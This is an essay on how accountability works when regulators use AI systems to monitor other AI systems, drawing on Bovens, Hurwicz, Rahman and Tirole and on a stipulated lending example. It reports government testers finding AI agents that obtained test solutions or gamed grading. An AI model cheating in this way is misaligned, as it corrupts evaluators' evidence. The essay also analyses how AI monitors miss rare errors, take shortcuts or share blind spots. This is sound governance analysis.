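# Who holds the AI overseer to account when oversight itself is automated

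## What automated oversight is and what accountability requires

Automated oversight is the use of artificial intelligence by public bodies to monitor other AI systems. Banks use AI to decide who gets a loan, trading firms use it to buy and sell, and software companies sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. The regulators and government testers who monitor these systems have far more records than their staff can read, and some have begun to use AI to read them. Courts, parliaments and auditors have long experience of holding human inspectors to account, but it is less clear what they should do when the inspector is software, or who should appear before them when it makes a mistake.

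An *AI overseer* is an AI system that a public body uses, or relies on, to monitor, test or judge another AI system, the *overseen system*. A compliance AI that a bank runs to check its own lending model counts as an AI overseer only if a regulator relies on it, for example by accepting its reports in place of an inspection.

An AI overseer checks other AI models, while the models it checks may make decisions about people, such as refusing a mortgage or picking households for tax inspection. The overseer's mistakes can be harder to notice. An applicant whom a credit model turns down at least learns of the refusal, but nobody is notified when the overseer fails to flag that refusal as unlawful.

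An AI overseer is also different from a "human in the loop", a person who supervises an AI, such as the bank employee who approves each of the credit model's recommendations. In automated oversight a machine does the supervising, and a person may or may not supervise it in turn. Some senior officials doubt that a human in the loop is the right requirement. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

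### Where public bodies already use it

The clearest cases of automated oversight come from the testing of AI agents. Each test leaves a transcript, a record of what the agent wrote and did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has used language models to search these transcripts for cheating. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, published in December 2025, explained that CAISI had run too many models on too many tests for staff to read every transcript. The language models found agents that had obtained the solutions and agents that had gamed the grading, and people confirmed each instance of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI warned that spot checks by hand can miss something as infrequent as cheating. Its 2026 *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* again recommended AI tools as a way for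 evaluators to keep up with agents that work for longer and longer stretches.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has the same volume problem. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. If they averaged two dozen pages, the set ran to about 150,000. In autumn 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators choose which parts of an agent's work to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

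Financial regulators are moving in the same direction, though much of the evidence concerns plans. Rathi (2026), chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told an industry audience in June that the FCA was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it takes in a billion rows of data a day (*Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). By October, he also planned for agents to review cases and flag gaps for staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*. Human specialists would keep the difficult judgments, and the draft speech gave no timetable. Staffing is part of the motive. The FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and is due to take on the anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep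 Up* (2026). Other agencies were already using AI to monitor exposures and communication, Davis (2026) reported on 4 December in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*.

Market monitoring only partly fits the definition of an AI overseer, because market data record trades by people as well as machines. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* fits more closely. It is a joint project with the FCA and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority to prototype tools that supervisors could use to test the AI models banks use to approve mortgages and set card limits. The tools would show which factors drove a decision and how much changing those factors would affect it. Under the project, banks remain responsible for explaining the models.

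### The lending example

Suppose that a country's banks use AI systems to make loan decisions, and that the financial regulator has bought an AI overseer from a software vendor to review those decisions. A small team at the regulator operates the overseer, setting the threshold at which a decision is flagged and choosing which flags to follow up. An agency head runs the regulator, and a minister answers to parliament for the policy area.

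The overseer reads 1,000,000 decisions a month, of which 1,000 are unlawful. It flags 800 of the unlawful decisions and 49,950 (5%) of the 999,000 lawful ones. A *miss* is a violation that the overseer fails to flag, and a *false alarm* is lawful conduct that it flags.

| | Unlawful decisions | Lawful decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 (false alarms) | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 (misses) | 949,050 | 949,250 |
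| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All these numbers are stipulations, picked for easy arithmetic, and say nothing about how well any real system performs.

The set-up has a loose precedent in US lending. Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and requires them to give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes how examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau checked whether credit card lenders' scoring models, some of them built with machine learning, complied with that law. The examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. They then used automated methods to search for alternative models, and for most of the models they reviewed, found some that seemed to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. They directed the lenders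 to search for such alternatives themselves.

The lending example differs from this precedent in two ways. People ran the CFPB's examinations with help from automated methods, whereas the invented regulator has software read every file first. The CFPB also found its disparities in statistics across many applicants, where each refusal might look acceptable on its own. In the example, each decision is assumed to be either lawful or unlawful, although real discrimination is often harder to identify in a single file.

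### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) repeats the view that its roots go back to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to give a count of what they owned. The relationship has since almost completely reversed, and authorities now owe an account to citizens. An AI overseer's monthly report to the regulator follows the older pattern, in which the authority receives the account. Accountability in the modern sense starts when the regulator has to answer to someone else for that report.

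People also use "accountability" as general praise for officials who behave openly and fairly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which one party can call another to account. Only the second sense provides a yes-or-no test for institutions.

In the 2007 article, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the party to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The public can also be a forum, although Bovens observes that panels and interest groups often lack the power to judge or sanction. An arrangement that lacks any of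 these parts is not accountability. A press release, for example, explains conduct, but it isn't addressed to a particular forum and its author had no duty to issue it.

Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of sanctions, arguing that an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. The definition uses the word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, typically exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to press the minister.

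### Who can be the actor

If the AI overseer in the lending example takes the actor's place, some of the parts fit quite well. The software can produce a log of every decision it has read. A forum can question it in ways no official would tolerate, for instance by running one loan file through it a thousand times and changing only the applicant's age. It can also state reasons in plain language, though these deserve suspicion. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model's account of its own reasoning may be plausible yet have no real link to how it reached the answer.

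Justifying conduct is harder than explaining it. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks why the regulator tolerates false alarms on 5% of lawful loans. Someone at the regulator, not the software, chose that rate by setting the threshold or accepting the vendor's default. That decision traded off the burden on banks against the harm to applicants, so the committee needs to hear from the person who made it.

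An automated overseer does not fit the consequences part of accountability at all, because nobody can fine it, dismiss it, damage its career or vote it out. If the regulator retrains it or switches it off, the consequence falls on the regulator, which loses a tool, and on the vendor, which may lose a contract. As Bovens describes it, accountability works partly because actors foresee a bad verdict and adjust beforehand. The overseer has no office, budget or reputation to protect, so a hearing next month will change how it reads loan files only if the prospect leads its operators to change it.

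So the actor has to be a person or an organisation, and there are several candidates. So many people contribute to what a public body does that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can deal with this in four ways. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do. It can hold the head responsible for everyone, as parliaments do with ministers. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, though Bovens thinks this is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do.

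In the lending example, the regulator as a body can answer in court for an enforcement action based on a false alarm. The agency head can explain why the regulator automated the reading and what standard of accuracy it demanded, and can be dismissed for those decisions. The minister can answer to parliament for the law and the budget, though seldom for a single finding if the regulator is independent. The operators can explain the threshold and the flags they left unread, and can be disciplined. The vendor probably knows most about the model's weaknesses, but it owes explanations to the regulator under a contract, and any penalty is likely to be commercial.

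None of them has all the relevant information. Reed and colleagues, writing about firms that use AI, argue that rules of responsibility presume an actor who both knows the risks and can control them, and that AI supply chains separate that knowledge from that control. The developer knows the model's limits but not how it will be used, and the user may not know those limits. They find that regulators are aware of the problem, and quote the Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned, on the absence of a responsible party. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, and keep the firm that uses the AI as the primary actor. In the lending example, the regulator is the one using the AI, so it would be the primary actor. This seems the right default, since the regulator decided to rely on the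 software and can stop.

### Transparency, accuracy and control

Three other properties often pass for accountability. An AI overseer can have any of them without it.

Transparency is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. If the regulator publishes the overseer's code, its threshold and a monthly count of flags, but no court, committee or auditor has the power to demand an answer about any of it, the regulator can ignore whatever people find. Openness helps a forum that already exists, as Bovens says of freedom of information, but it does not create one. A regulator might instead keep the threshold secret, because banks that knew it could tune their lending models to stay just below it, but have to defend the threshold every year before an audit office in a closed session. The regulator would then be accountable for the overseer even though the overseer is opaque to the public.

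The case of accuracy is harder. Imagine an overseer that flags all 1,000 unlawful loans in a month and none of the lawful ones, but neither it nor anyone on its behalf answers to anybody. Accountability might add only extra work that month. But the count of 1,000 depends on a standard of what is unlawful, which somebody chose and nobody has to defend. The overseer could also do worse the next month, when the banks change their models, and no one outside the regulator could find out or do anything about it. Accuracy describes how a system performed on certain cases, whereas accountability is a standing arrangement that applies in bad months too. Accountability doesn't guarantee good results, since the overseer with 200 misses could belong to a regulator that explains every one of them to a committee with the power to cut its budget.

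Control is the concept closest to accountability, and some political scientists define accountability as control, so that an agent is accountable if the principal, the party that gave it the task, can control it. Bovens regards accountability as one form of control among several, because orders, budgets and incentives also direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain anything. Suppose the minister can change the overseer's threshold at will and has it raised for a single favoured bank. The minister fully controls the software, but if no forum can ask about the change, nobody has to account for it. An audit office cannot change the threshold, but it can require the regulator to explain who changed it and why, and put the answer before parliament.

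## The argument that every overseer needs another overseer

A regulator can answer for its AI overseer only if someone can tell how well the overseer works. In the opinion piece *AI auditing AI*, Shark, a scholar of public administration, argues that people can no longer keep up with AI systems on their own and that other AI systems should do most of the checking. Shark then asks who audits the auditor, and suggests that people must stay involved at some point, or perhaps that a third level of AI could check the second.

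Written out in steps, the worry is this:

1. Whoever exercises oversight power must answer to someone who is able to check how they use it.
2. An AI overseer works at a volume that people cannot check.
3. So its checker must be another AI.
4. That AI also exercises oversight power.

The checking AI therefore needs its own checker, which for the same reason must be a third AI, and so on. This chain, the *regress of overseers*, either never ends or ends with an AI that nobody can check. Since software cannot be held to account, "answer" in premise 1 must refer to the people who run it.

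### Juvenal, Plato and Hurwicz

The question "who will guard the guards?" comes from the sixth satire of the Roman poet Juvenal, though many editors think someone else inserted the lines. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and post guards. The poet replies that nobody will guard the guards, and that a clever wife will start with them. About five centuries earlier, Plato's *Republic* took the opposite view. Socrates says that a city's guardians must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

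*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture (2007), sets these two passages side by side. It approaches the problem through mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Models in this field often assume that players choose only among legal moves. Real people can also cheat, so Hurwicz counted a rule as successfully enforced when cheating is less attractive than complying. That takes enforcers, who can cheat too. If each enforcer needs a guardian, and each guardian needs another, the rule needs infinitely many guardians, which Hurwicz noted are not usually available.

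Glaucon in effect rejects premise 1 by holding that good enough guardians need no oversight. A software vendor makes the same argument when it tells the regulator that its overseer is too accurate to need auditing. But someone has to establish that accuracy, and doing so is a check. *On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak, 2024) finds a similar argument in the theory of monarchy, where the king answers only to God, who is perfect and so needs no review. This satisfies everyone as long as they all believe it, but nobody can confirm it.

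Hurwicz thought Juvenal too pessimistic and offered several ways out. One is a physical device that works without a guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. In the lending example, the regulator could keep the overseer's log in a form that its operators can add to but not erase. Someone would still have to decide what goes into the log, and read it. Hurwicz called such devices perhaps the least important of his remedies.

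He put more weight on people he called *intervenors*, who want the rules obeyed and have the power or standing to make lower-level guardians obey them. He said some judges are like this, although such people may be rare. A chain of guardians that ends with an intervenor is finite, but it depends on finding one.

Supervisors need less virtue if they are elected. Even if both they and the guards are corrupt, the supervisors have a reason to make the guards do their job, because voters can remove them from office. Hurwicz ends the chain with citizens as the "top level" guardians. They need no guardian to make them care, since they are the people the guards are supposed to protect. He added that a suitable mix of rewards and punishments may also keep self-interested officials honest. He claimed only that enforcement is not always impossible, and he described his evidence as "casual empiricism".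 He also suggested that Prohibition may have been impossible to enforce under any arrangement in the society of its time.

Hurwicz's voters have the power to end the chain of overseers, but they need to know that something has gone wrong. Bribery can produce the "aroused public" he wrote of. The 200 unlawful loan decisions that the overseer misses each month probably won't, because the applicants do not know that the overseer missed them. Voters therefore depend on somebody else to find those decisions.

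### When an endless chain is a problem

An endless chain is sometimes harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, each of which has a successor. This troubles few people, since we have no reason to expect the numbers to run out. An endless chain, or regress, is *vicious* if it conflicts with something else we know, or if it fails to do the job it was supposed to do.

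The encyclopedia illustrates the latter with borrowed sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the borrowing stops somewhere, the sugar came from whoever lent it first. But if the chain goes on forever, Anne gains a bag of sugar without anyone losing one. Each loan makes sense on its own, but nothing explains why there is any sugar to lend.

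Juvenal's regress can fail in two ways, which Wieland's *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* sets out as separate versions. In the first, every unreliable person has a guardian, every guardian is unreliable, and the number of guardians is finite. These claims contradict each other if even one person is unreliable, so some unreliable people must go unguarded. In the second, hiring a guardian achieves nothing until that guardian is also guarded, and the same is true of every further guardian, so hiring guardians never gets anyone guarded.

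A shortage of overseers matters less when they are software, because a regulator can run another copy of an AI for the price of the computing. The other version of the argument, that each checker's verdict is worthless until another checker has confirmed it, matters more. If that is true, even a thousand AI checkers in a row would not help.

Whether an overseer's verdict is worthless without another overseer above it depends on what the chain of oversight is supposed to pass along. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, doesn't need to be passed along. A regulator that must answer to a court is accountable to it, whether or not the court answers to anyone. People may have good reasons to want the court to be accountable as well, but that is a separate demand.

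If an audit office's only evidence that an AI overseer works is a report from a second AI, that evidence is only as credible as the report. The philosopher Graham Priest, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it is active. Either all of them are active or none are, and nothing in the row explains which. Similarly, if each AI checker's approval is only as credible as the next one's, nothing in the row establishes whether any of them is credible. Adding more checkers won't help, so somebody has to test at least one of them by other means.

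### What people can learn from a sample

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that a person can check a large number of records by reading a sample of them. That check will not always come in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to monitor AI agents in real time, and to override them, when the agents act at superhuman speed and scale. But overseers are usually held to account after the event, and a sample may be enough for that.

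Suppose staff read *n* records drawn at random from a pile in which a fraction *p* are violations. The chance that they find no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 records, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So if staff read 300 records and find no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. The size of the pile hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 records give about the same limit for a pile of ten million as for a pile of a hundred thousand.

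For common errors, then, premise 2 is false. But the misses in the lending example are rare. The overseer leaves 949,250 decisions unflagged, of which 200 (about 0.02%) are unlawful. The table shows what random samples of the unflagged decisions would reveal, assuming the reader recognises any unlawful decision they see.

| Unflagged files read | Chance of finding at least one miss | Misses a month that a clean sample cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
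|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | about 9,400 |
| 1,000 | 19% | about 2,800 |
| 3,300 | 50% | about 860 |
| 14,000 | 95% | about 200 |

A clean sample of 300 is almost useless here, because the ceiling of 9,400 misses is far above the 1,000 unlawful decisions the banks make each month. Even if the overseer flagged none of them, a sample of 300 unflagged files would contain no unlawful decisions about 73% of the time.

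Staff would have to read about 14,000 files to be likely to find even one miss. At half an hour each, that is 7,000 hours, or roughly four people working for a year. A national regulator could do this occasionally, though probably not every month. Finding one miss would also give staff little idea of how many there are. To estimate the monthly number to within a quarter either way, they would have to read more than 200,000 files.

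False alarms are much easier to check. Of the 50,750 decisions that the overseer flags, more than 98% are lawful, so a sample of 300 flags would contain about 295 false alarms. People can therefore measure how often the overseer flags banks' lawful decisions, but its failures to protect applicants remain mostly hidden. CAISI's warning that spot checks can miss infrequent cheating by AI agents reflects the same arithmetic. Premise 2 still holds for rare errors, which may well be the most important.

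### Checkers that are not AI systems

Premise 3 follows from premise 2 only if the checker has to repeat the overseer's work. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Some unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which does not require reading everything an agency has done, and it led to arrests and prosecutions. The operation also advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thinks it reasonable to attribute it to self-interest. The officials did not need to be unusually honest to act as they did.

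Software can be tested in much the same way. In a *known-answer test*, the tester plants a case whose right answer is already known among the real ones. An audit office could plant a few hundred invented loan decisions that are plainly unlawful and count how many the overseer flags. Its staff would not have to search for rare violations, but they would learn only about the kinds they had thought to invent.

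Other checkers don't have to work at the volume of an AI, because each deals with a single case. A rejected applicant knows things about her own finances that no file contains, and a court can hear her challenge or appeal without reading the other 999,999 decisions. A bank that the overseer has wrongly flagged has a financial reason to contest the flag and lawyers to do it.

However, banks will complain about false alarms that the regulator follows up, while misses will seldom produce a complaint. A similar imbalance appears in restorative justice, in which the people affected by an offence meet and agree how to put it right. *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* (Braithwaite, 2006) cites a survey by Roche of 25 such programmes in six countries. Roche found that participants holding each other to account more often prevented overly harsh outcomes, while oversight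 from above more often prevented overly lenient ones. Criminal justice differs greatly from bank supervision, but a false alarm is harsh on a bank and a miss is lenient. If the regulator relies on complaints, it should expect to correct mainly false alarms, unless a consumer group or another body with an interest in the misses can get the data.

### Smaller tasks and mutual checks

Premise 4 is true almost by definition, since an AI that a public body relies on to judge an AI overseer is itself an AI overseer. But the second overseer may have much less to check than the first. If each check covers a tenth as many decisions as the one before, three further checks bring 1,000,000 decisions down to 1,000, which a few people can read. If each AI instead rereads everything the previous one read, the job never becomes small enough for people to take over.

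When people review only a fraction of the decisions, that fraction has to help them judge the whole. If they review only the decisions that the overseer flagged, they have about 95% fewer to read, but they see none of the violations it missed. A better arrangement might have a second AI search the unflagged decisions and send the 1,000 most suspicious to human reviewers. If the reviewers find that 100 of these are unlawful, they know from their own reading, without having to trust the second AI, that the overseer missed at least 100 violations. They still don't know how many violations both systems missed.

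A chain of overseers can also end by looping back to an earlier overseer. Hurwicz imagines a treasure with three guards. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Since another guard watches each of them, they don't need a fourth.

Bendor and Swistak prove that everyone in a finite organisation can be reviewed only if the chain of reviewers loops back on itself. If every member has a reviewer, the chain from a member to her reviewer, to that reviewer's reviewer and so on never ends. Because the number of people is limited, the chain must eventually return to someone already in it. A strict hierarchy has no such loops, so it always leaves somebody at the top unreviewed. Braithwaite makes the same point less formally. He argues that the only cure for a corrupt guardian at the top of a hierarchy is another guardian above,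 whereas guardians in a circle can check each other. For example, he would have prosecutors check restorative justice meetings, and courts, the media and human rights groups check prosecutors.

A circle of guards can easily fail, though. Hurwicz's three guards succeed only if being watched makes a guard behave truthfully, which Hurwicz assumes. The guards might also collude. Bendor and Swistak illustrate this with the Roman triumvirate, in which Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus, and Crassus reviews Caesar. Each formally has a reviewer, but the three together answer to no one and can divide the spoils. Bendor and Swistak prove that to rule out both a single unaccountable ruler and an unaccountable group, every two members of the organisation must be able to review each other, directly or through intermediaries. Elections help because they let people at the bottom of the organisation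 review those at the top. The theorem concerns who reviews whom, and does not guarantee that any of the reviews are competent.

Braithwaite worries about groupthink as well as corruption, and wants every circle to face a separate source of power outside it. AI overseers make this more pressing because they can fail together without colluding. If three vendors trained their models on similar data, each model might approve the next while all three overlooked the same unlawful loans, a problem Shark calls "shared blind spots". Somebody in the circle needs evidence that does not come from the other members, such as a planted case or a file a person has read.

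The members of the circle also need a reason to keep checking. *Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) models how rulers with nobody above them can bind themselves to laws. They share power more widely than they would later like, so that more people benefit from the arrangement and want to defend it. Software has no such stake, so a circle of AI overseers can last only if the organisations that run them have one, and those organisations should lose something when they let a failure pass. The organisations also have to be separate, because three overseers bought and operated by the same team at the regulator would not hold one another to account.

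### The last link

The argument establishes that adding more AI checkers cannot by itself supply the evidence a forum needs, but not that oversight by AI must be endless or unaccountable. At some point people have to be able to check a link in the chain themselves, and the result has to give them some evidence about the links they cannot check.

How hard that is depends on the information available. Bendor and Swistak, writing about non-experts who review specialists, call a review "easy" if there is good information about the specialist's performance and "hard" if there is not. They think the director of a veterans' hospital is easier to review than the US Secretary of State. In the lending example, the overseer's false alarms are easy to review and its misses are hard, but the misses become easier if an audit office plants its own cases or pays people to read 14,000 files. But if the regulator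 picks the files or the vendor writes the test cases, the audit office will be checking a report about the overseer and will have to take the overseer's performance on trust.

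## Delegating oversight to an agent that knows more than you do

The vendor of an AI overseer knows more about the product than the regulator that buys it, and the regulator knows more than parliament about how it uses the product. Economists call this an *information asymmetry*, in which the *agent*, who does a task, knows more about it than the *principal*, who assigned it. An agent in this sense is a person or an organisation, such as a contractor or a bank, not an AI agent.

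### Hidden information and hidden action

*Hidden information* is something the agent knows about its own situation that the principal does not. *Hidden action* is something the agent does, or fails to do, that the principal cannot see. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes a regulator that can observe only a firm's final costs. If they are high, the regulator cannot tell whether the firm started with poor technology or its managers made little effort to save money.

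The regulator in the lending example has the same difficulty with its vendor. Suppose the overseer flags very few loan decisions about self-employed applicants. The regulator can't tell from the flags whether the vendor knew from its own trials that the model handles irregular incomes badly (hidden information) or saved on computing by giving long files to a smaller model (hidden action).

The way the regulator pays can make this worse. Under a fixed price, the vendor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont found that when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, such contracts tend to produce low quality at low cost. Reimbursing the vendor's costs removes the reason to skimp on quality, but also the reason to control spending. The quality of an AI overseer is especially hard to judge, because the regulator may not learn what it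 missed even after years of use.

A vendor may also hide how cheaply it can improve. If it shows this year that it can halve the misses at little cost, the regulator may demand that improvement next year and pay less for it. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a regulator can limit it by committing to infrequent reviews, so that the firm keeps its savings for a while. That conflicts with accountability, since an audit office would probably want to see the figures every year.

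### Who monitors the monitor

A principal that cannot watch its agent can hire a monitor. In the lending example, the regulator is the principal, the banks are the agents, and the AI overseer and its vendor are together the monitor. One level up, parliament is the principal, the regulator is the agent, and the audit office is the monitor.

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the person monitoring a team of workers. Each team member bears the full burden of working harder but gets only a share of the extra earnings, so each is tempted to *shirk*, or do less than the job requires. A monitor can watch for shirking but can also shirk. Alchian and Demsetz proposed making the monitor the *residual claimant*, who keeps whatever the firm has left after paying everyone else and so loses money by letting the team shirk.

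The economist David Rahman borrowed their question for the title of an article, *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012). A 2010 draft of the article points out a flaw in their answer. If the monitor pays the workers' wages, and those wages depend on the monitor's report, the monitor gains by reporting that the workers did badly.

The answer works even less well for a public regulator, because supervising banks produces no profit to hand over. The nearest equivalent would be to let the vendor keep a share of the fines, which would give it a reason to find violations but also to defend all 49,950 false alarms.

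### Rahman's secret tests

Rahman starts with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check the cash in the till against the night's bills. She hires Bob to do it and report any mismatch. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can report whichever result earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

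Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the cash to know which answer will get him paid.

The formal version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The principal usually tells Friday to work, but on a share *m* of occasions secretly tells Friday to shirk.
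2. Robinson, who does not know the instruction, either watches Friday, which costs *c* in effort, or rests.
3. Robinson reports that Friday worked or that Friday shirked.
4. The principal pays Robinson a bonus *B* if the report matches the secret instruction, and nothing if it does not.

Friday earns a reward only for working when told to, and only if Robinson confirms it, so Friday has a reason to follow the instruction. Suppose *m* is below one half. If Robinson watches, the report always matches and Robinson ends up with *B* − *c*. If Robinson rests, the best guess is "worked", which is right on a share 1 − *m* of occasions and earns (1 − *m*)*B* on average. Watching is therefore worthwhile if

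*B* − *c* > (1 − *m*)*B*, which simplifies to *mB* > *c*.

The left side is Robinson's average loss from guessing, and the right side is the effort saved. If 5% of the instructions are secret tests and the effort of watching is worth 10, the bonus must be more than 200.

Rahman's own contract uses two different bonuses. A correct "shirked" earns *c*/*m*, and a correct "worked" earns *c*/(1 − *m*). With the same numbers, these come to 200 and about 10.53. Robinson then earns an average of 20 by watching, or 10 after subtracting the cost of effort. Resting and guessing also earns an average of 10, whichever guess Robinson makes. Watching is therefore only as good as resting, but slightly larger bonuses would make it better.

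The simpler calculation also gives 200, but paying a single bonus of 200 for every correct report costs the principal 200 per check, whereas Rahman's pair of rewards costs an average of 20. Only the rare answer needs a large reward, because a lazy monitor would never guess it.

| Share of secret tests | Bonus for a correct "shirked" | Bonus for a correct "worked" | Average payment per check |
|---|---|---|---|
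| 5% | 200 | 10.53 | 20 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10.10 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10.01 | 20 |

With fewer tests, Friday wastes less time shirking on instruction, but the prizes must be bigger. Rahman acknowledges that real budgets limit how rare the tests can be. They also cannot stop altogether. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report "worked" without looking, and Friday would soon notice that nobody was watching.

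Public bodies already run known-answer tests of this kind. In two of Rahman's examples, the US Transportation Security Administration superimposed bomb images on airport scanner screens, and police investigators dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see if the officers would hand them in. The US Government Accountability Office has smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the border patrols.

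Rahman also uses the model to stop the regress of overseers. In Rahman's sense, a shortcut is undetectable only if Robinson's reports follow the same pattern as if he were watching properly, whatever Friday does. Such a shortcut still catches Friday shirking, so it is itself a form of monitoring. Ann would lose nothing if Bob weighed the coins instead of counting them and was right just as often. Only detectable shortcuts need discouraging, and the secret tests discourage them.

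The condition "whatever Friday does" is hard to meet. An AI overseer that takes a shortcut might match a careful reader on all of last year's loans and still fail when a bank finds a new way to break the law. A regulator that has tested the overseer only on last year's violations cannot conclude that the shortcut is harmless.

### Imperfect monitors and real violations

The calculation above assumes that a monitor who looks always gets the right answer, but the overseer in the lending example catches 80% of unlawful decisions and wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones. Suppose 5% of its files were planted violations, the rest were lawful, and the vendor earned the same bonus for every correct answer. The overseer would be right on 94.25% of the files. The vendor would earn more if the overseer flagged nothing, because it would then be right on 95%.

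So no single bonus, however large, would give the vendor a reason to run this overseer properly. The regulator has to pay more for catching a violation than for passing a lawful file. If reading a file properly costs 10, as before, bonuses slightly above 267 for catching a violation and 14 for passing a lawful file would be enough. These are higher than Rahman's 200 and 10.53 because the overseer sometimes loses a bonus even when it does its job.

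Another problem with Ann's deal is that if a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann has taken nothing, Bob gets paid only if he keeps quiet. This doesn't arise in Rahman's model, where the staff do as they are told once the right incentives are in place, but it could arise with banks, which sometimes break the law without any tester asking them to.

The problem is small as long as the monitor cannot tell planted violations from real ones. If 5% of the files are planted violations and 0.1% of the rest are real ones, about 98% of the violations the monitor sees are planted, so it does best to report them all. A monitor that can tell the difference does best by reporting the planted violations and hiding the real ones. The tester can at least avoid rewarding silence by planting lawful files as well as unlawful ones and basing the bonus only on the planted files.

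Ann could cheat too, by falsely claiming to have taken money from the till and then refusing to pay Bob when he reports no mismatch. Khalil, Lawarree and Scott (2013), in *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information*, study principals who alone see the evidence against an agent. The agent can trust such a principal only if the principal gains nothing from imposing a penalty, for instance because the money must go to charity. They call this "burning money" and look for less wasteful arrangements, such as having a third party do the monitoring, although the agent may then bribe the third party.

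A regulator that tests its vendor could first deposit the planted files and their answers with the audit office. The vendor would then know that the regulator could not change the answers to avoid paying, and Parliament would have some assurance that the regulator had not dropped the questions its overseer got wrong.

### When someone can buy the monitor

Secret tests stop working if Friday tells Robinson what the instruction was. Both can then make less effort, and Robinson still collects the bonus. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. He describes a version of the contract that gives Friday no reason to volunteer the information truthfully, but this version cannot stop Robinson from buying the information.

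The French economist Jean Tirole published the first formal analysis of such deals in 1986. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier working paper, explains the idea with a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. Inspecting the pieces takes the engineer no effort in this example, so laziness is not an issue. If the engineer earns a fixed salary, he has no reason to lie about the number of faults, and the employer can pay the worker less when he reports more of them.

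Now suppose the worker can secretly share this pay with the engineer. Together they do best if the engineer always understates the faults. If the employer has no other evidence of quality, the engineer's reports become worthless. Independent evidence of quality, such as customer returns, would make the engineer useful again.

To prevent a deal, the principal must make honesty pay at least as well as the agent's best offer. In the version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes, a higher authority pays a regulatory agency a reward whenever it reveals a fact that the firm would like to hide. The firm can capture the agency by offering at least as much. So if *R* is the reward and *G* is the most that the firm would pay to keep the fact hidden, the authority needs

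*R* > *G*.

Suppose a bank would lose 50,000 in fines and compensation if an unlawful loan decision were reported. If the monitor's reward for reporting it is 20,000, any bribe between 20,000 and 50,000 leaves both better off. The reward has to exceed 50,000 to rule this out. A "bribe" in these models can be any favour, such as the promise of a well-paid job.

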